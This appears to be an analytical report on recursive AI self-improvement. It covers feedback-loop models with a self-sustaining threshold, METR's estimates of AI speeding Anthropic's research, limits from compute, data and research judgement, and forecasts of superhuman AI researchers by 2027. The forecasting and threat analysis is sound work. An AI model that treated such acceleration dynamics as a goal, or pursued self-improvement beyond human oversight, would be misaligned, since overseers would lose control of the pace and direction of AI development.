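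None of these gains measures how much sooner the next Gemini will arrive, though AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time comes closer.

### What outsiders have checked

Some outsiders have tested the released models. Epoch AI has scored GPT-6.2 Astra on its own index, which partly checks OpenAI's claims about its progress. The UK's AI Security Institute and other groups tested the model's cyber or biological abilities before the system card came out, but Zvi's review mentions no outside test behind the self-improvement rating.

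OpenAI's figures for its internal work, including success rates, interventions, agent hours, spending and staff surveys, all come from its own records, and no outsider appears to have checked them against the underlying sessions. Naam's analysis starts from the published charts, so it tests OpenAI's interpretation but not its data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* has two university co-authors, but it discloses that both worked as paid contractors for OpenAI.

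OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can do research, and a political one, since it wants the law to require every laboratory to report such indicators. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that around the time of the September report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Evidence of rapid automation would support both OpenAI's marketing and Pachocki's call. But OpenAI also published the 25% success rate on inference code and its researchers' complaints about slop, which support neither. An evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could settle much of the remaining doubt by grading a random sample of sessions by hand and comparing the results with the classifier's.

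## Whether the feedback can sustain itself: models and forecasts

Suppose each unit of improvement in AI leads to *g* more units in the next round. At *g* = 0.5, one unit brings another half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches 2. At *g* = 0.9 it approaches 10, and at *g* = 1 or more it grows without limit. Below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − *g*), so a small change in *g* matters much more when *g* is already close to 1. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

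Nobody has measured *g* for AI research directly. A calibration from September 2026 implies a value a little over a half, which is enough to speed up progress considerably but not enough for the loop to sustain itself. Several forecasters expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. The calibration and the forecasts could both be true, because an AI that can do all of the research might still improve each successor by less than the last.

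### The condition for self-sustaining feedback

The model of Cunningham and colleagues follows two quantities, the efficiency of a laboratory's algorithms and the capability of its AI. It describes each link between them by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In simplified notation, the loop sustains itself when

*s* + *b* × *c* > 1

*s* is how much the flow of new algorithmic improvements rises when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient and nothing else changes, so it shows whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. *b* is how much that flow rises when AI is 1% more capable, and *c* is how much AI capability rises when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

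The test holds the number of researchers and the stock of chips fixed. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls over time unless somebody adds researchers or chips. The growth rate stays constant if the sum is exactly 1, and rises without any such additions if it is above 1. AI adds the second term of the sum. Without it, the sum is just *s*, which is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries need more and more research to keep growing steadily.

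To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition becomes

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *r* is how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and *e* is how much research effort rises when AI is 1% more capable. The product follows an improvement once around the loop, so it is the *g* of the opening example.

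### Why the estimate falls short of the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They take *c* from how ECI scores rise with training compute, which implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

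The evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers were reporting a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Seven points then multiply research effort by about 1.85 instead of three, which adds another four points, then a little over two, and so on, for a total of about 16. This corresponds to a *g* of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

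Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and researchers' labour is only part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute counted equally, *g* would fall to about 0.3.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold uplift, each recent point would have added 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift per point is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

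The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table uses several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and keeps research effort growing threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, *r* | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 14% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

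In the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, but that row is hard to reconcile with the index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which should add nine to 10 points annually. A tenfold annual improvement in algorithms would add another 15, for a total of about 25, but the best models have gained only 14 to 16 points a year. A threefold improvement would bring the total to 16 to 18, much closer to the observed gain.

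Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating *e* from spending. If laboratories divide their money sensibly, the effect of better AI on research depends on the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop could sustain itself only if running AI researchers took up about half of the research budget. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Laboratories don't publish that share, although OpenAI said in July that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

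In a METR note, two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link, and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Whether the November figures change the answer

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, so METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with such a loop. At *g* = 0.5, every unit of progress from new staff and chips eventually becomes two. If a company keeps adding staff and chips at the same rate, its pace therefore levels off at twice what it would be without the loop.

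This gives a second way to estimate *g*. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, as METR guessed, it makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A loop with *g* = 0.4 would eventually reach that speed and stay there. METR's wider range, from 1.3 to three times the old pace, corresponds to values of about 0.2 to 0.5. These estimates are all below 1, but they hold only if the effect has finished building up. A loop with *g* = 1.1 would also pass through a doubling on its way to much higher speeds, and one year of data can't distinguish it from a loop that levels off.

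Repeating the September method with newer figures gives a similar result. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in October. The company's models were gaining 18 to 22 points a year on Epoch's index, or about 10 to 13 in seven months, so each point raised uplift by about 9% to 12%. That is at or somewhat above the earlier figure but below 15%. The surveys aren't directly comparable, and the internal model's score on the index is not public, so this is weak evidence that the loop has become stronger. The METR note does not redo the calibration with the November figures.

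Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger, and that the loop would have to be five to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a *g* of only 0.1 to 0.2, which would make AI progress about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. Naam's figure fits the survey of what OpenAI's researchers would give up to keep their agents, which suggested a gain of 10% to 15%. It fits less well with METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

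### What delays and other companies add

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches nearly the same threshold by a different route. Its condition is

*χa* / *σ* > 1

where *a* is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. A laboratory can have a high *χ* with many people still involved, if they check and use AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system whose work keeps failing its tests has a low one.

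The model also includes the delay before an improvement becomes a better research tool. If gains grow 1.5-fold per cycle and each cycle takes six months, the extra capability doubles in just over 10 months at best, however many researchers or chips the company adds. Only a shorter cycle or a larger gain per cycle would speed this up. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may therefore look like ordinary progress for some time. A company with many chips may also progress quickly while still far below the threshold.

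Companies also learn from each other, which Cunningham and colleagues' condition leaves out. For example, each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories might lead to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other, through published methods, departing staff or tools that both can buy. Neither laboratory would sustain the process alone, but together they would get 1.1 further units from each unit of improvement. An assessment of a single company, like METR's, could miss such a loop. Secrecy would weaken the loop, as would keeping the best models for internal use.

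### Harder ideas and scarce compute

In an Interconnects AI essay, Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that intelligence becomes harder to improve as science understands it better. Allen pointed to patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. The objection is sound, but the September calibration already includes it. The return to research compares how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew, during years when ideas were already getting harder to find, so subtracting the effect again would count it twice.

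The calibration could still be too optimistic if AI mainly speeds up kinds of research where the possible improvements soon run out. For example, a kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. By Amdahl's law, the other part limits the total gain, so progress would accelerate for a while and then stall unless AI learned to improve that part too. They call this pattern a "growth spurt". A new architecture could make easier improvements available again.

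Compute for experiments may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If every new idea needs a large test, having 10 times as many ideas helps little without more chips. Economists have tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

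One reply is that better researchers get more from each chip. *ai 2027*, a page on an unofficial wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises this argument from the *AI 2027* scenario. According to the scenario, about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast would make overall progress five times as fast even if compute stopped growing. This assumes that better algorithms work equally well with existing compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic gains have been much larger for big training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a laboratory that stopped adding compute would keep inventing better algorithms but soon stop benefiting from them.

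Another reply is that more capable AI models bring in revenue, which buys compute, which makes the next models better. Once a model of the feedback includes this economic loop, some of the growth in compute no longer counts as an outside input, and the whole system can accelerate even if the research loop's strength is below 1. But chips take time to make, and money isn't the only constraint. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

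Data could similarly limit progress, since some researchers think most algorithmic progress has really come from better training data. AI can help make more of this data, especially by building reinforcement learning environments, but OpenAI's agents built these without help only 29% of the time.

Giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute would settle how much compute matters, but nobody has run that experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 10% more progress from doubling researchers alone but 90% more from doubling both, faster AI labour would do little without new chips.

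### The length of training runs

Nobody can use a new model for research until the laboratory has finished pretraining, post-training and testing it. This delay limits how quickly the loop runs but does not determine whether it sustains itself. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model in some of its research. Adding those 14 days to the six-month cycle in the example above would increase the doubling time from about 10 months to 11.

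Many improvements don't have to wait for a full cycle. A laboratory can post-train an existing model again, as the agents in RSI Arena did in six days, or give it a better harness within hours. A faster kernel can speed up the next run. But these improvements bring smaller gains than a new base model and run out sooner. The loop could therefore run faster while yielding less each time, and the rate of progress is the product of its speed and its yield per cycle.

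### Research judgement

Lambert thinks automated research is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's prediction error, but a model with lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers combine many ideas and watch many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

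Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen also separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student said this might persist because a few ideas matter enormously and most matter little, while models tend to learn what is typical in their training data.

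TasteVal suggests that judgement is improving too, at least in how efficiently the best models use compute for experiments. Where tests need little compute, a laboratory can also run many of them instead of relying on judgement, but that works poorly for a change that only shows its value in a full training run. The fewer experiments a laboratory has the compute to run, the more it needs to choose them well.

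Even a strong feedback loop might improve only part of what AI can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take people years or decades, provided that a computer can easily check the work and the tasks need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts that AI will manage only tasks that would take people hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such narrow abilities could accelerate algorithmic research while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improve much more slowly.

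### Coordination, and Lambert's "lossy" loop

Lambert also doubts that a laboratory can use thousands of agents well. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some researchers can manage 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so each added agent contributes less. People will still decide who gets the chips, because no company will hand over billions of dollars' worth of compute without oversight.

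Laboratories have already gone some way past those numbers. Over 10% of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once in October. According to *2027*, a post on the blog therandomarchivist, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Neither figure measures how much each additional agent contributed. If returns fell as steeply as Lambert expects, the number of agents could grow many times over with little effect on the pace of research.

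Lambert attributes the losses in what he calls "lossy self-improvement" to repetition, supervision and competing goals. He expects AI to take over engineering and then routine model research, such as tuning settings and running minor experiments. He does not see a similar path to the discoveries needed for new kinds of AI, such as models that keep learning after training. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear, though it may still be rapid for a year or more.

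Whether that prediction differs from other people's depends on the scale. A steady gain of 15 points a year on the ECI is a straight line, but in Cunningham and colleagues' model it comes from computing power and algorithms that both grow exponentially. An explosion would require faster than exponential growth. *From AGI to ASI* explains that in hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with capability, so the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. In real systems some limit bends the curve into an S-shape well before then, but nobody knows where that bend lies for AI research.

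Lambert wrote before METR's assessment. A lasting doubling of Anthropic's pace would be evidence against his prediction of linear progress, at least for one company, but not against his claim that losses keep the feedback loop from running away.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 participants in August and September 2025, before the jump in AI coding ability that engineers reported. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Compute was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

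People inside the companies had seen more of the recent progress, but they also had money and careers tied to it. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism. The sample can't show which view is more common, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some came through recommendations.

In a METR pilot study from the same summer, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave 8%. This is one of the few forecasts of acceleration itself. Most of the forecasts from 2026 are about what level of ability AI will reach.

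In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI that "could autonomously build its own successor". On 12 October, according to a post by therandomarchivist, he moved his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. TasteVal had eased his main doubt, which was that AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments are worth running. The same post reports that Anthropic, in its safety planning, considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027.

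The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's next update, in August, moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

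*Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) came out five days after METR's assessment. All six forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

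### How much the new forecasts depend on one estimate

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads | late 2027 |
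| Extend the rising value of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The fourth method projects the link that Cunningham and colleagues find hardest to measure. Lifland and colleagues argue that each ECI point must recently have been adding more to research than the one before, and they extend that increase in a straight line. If they are right about the trend, *g* is rising quickly and an average over the past two years is a poor guide to 2027. But they have to infer the trend either from staff surveys, which gives December, or from the assumption that AI contributed almost nothing a year earlier, which gives July.

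The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most rely on figures from Anthropic, and the earliest date depends directly on METR's estimate. Before November, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then, so keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate leaves those with the fastest growth. If AI's true effect at Anthropic was closer to 1.2, these are the wrong futures. When the group also required that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May, the date moved later, because growth since then looked less steep than in the typical fast future.

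Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. The group's earlier comparison with *AI 2027*, quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts, put uplift at 17% of the scenario's prediction. In November the group calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. AI research may have sped up greatly in between, but such a large reversal also shows how much the comparison depends on which measure of AI's contribution the forecasters use.

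Other readers of the METR assessment drew different conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected case. He reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause.

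### Definitions and real disagreements

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using the same term for different things. The blog post *2027* quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on new models. Lambert would agree that this kind of AI-assisted research is happening. Clark is forecasting something much harder, a system that could do all of this work alone.

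A Superhuman AI Researcher lies between the two. A company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still do far better with both, so reaching that milestone would not mean that people had stopped contributing to the research. It also would not prove that *g* had passed 1. Clark's prediction for 2027 could also come true without the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues define.

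Part of the disagreement is factual, so better definitions would not settle it. In the median case of the filtered model, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026, while Lambert doesn't expect AI to replace top researchers any time soon. This matters because Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to speed up the remaining progress. A commenter on one of Lambert's earlier Interconnects posts estimated that people without AI might need about five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A fivefold speed-up would reduce that to one year, but if judgement or compute limited the speed-up to 1.5 times, it would still take more than three years.
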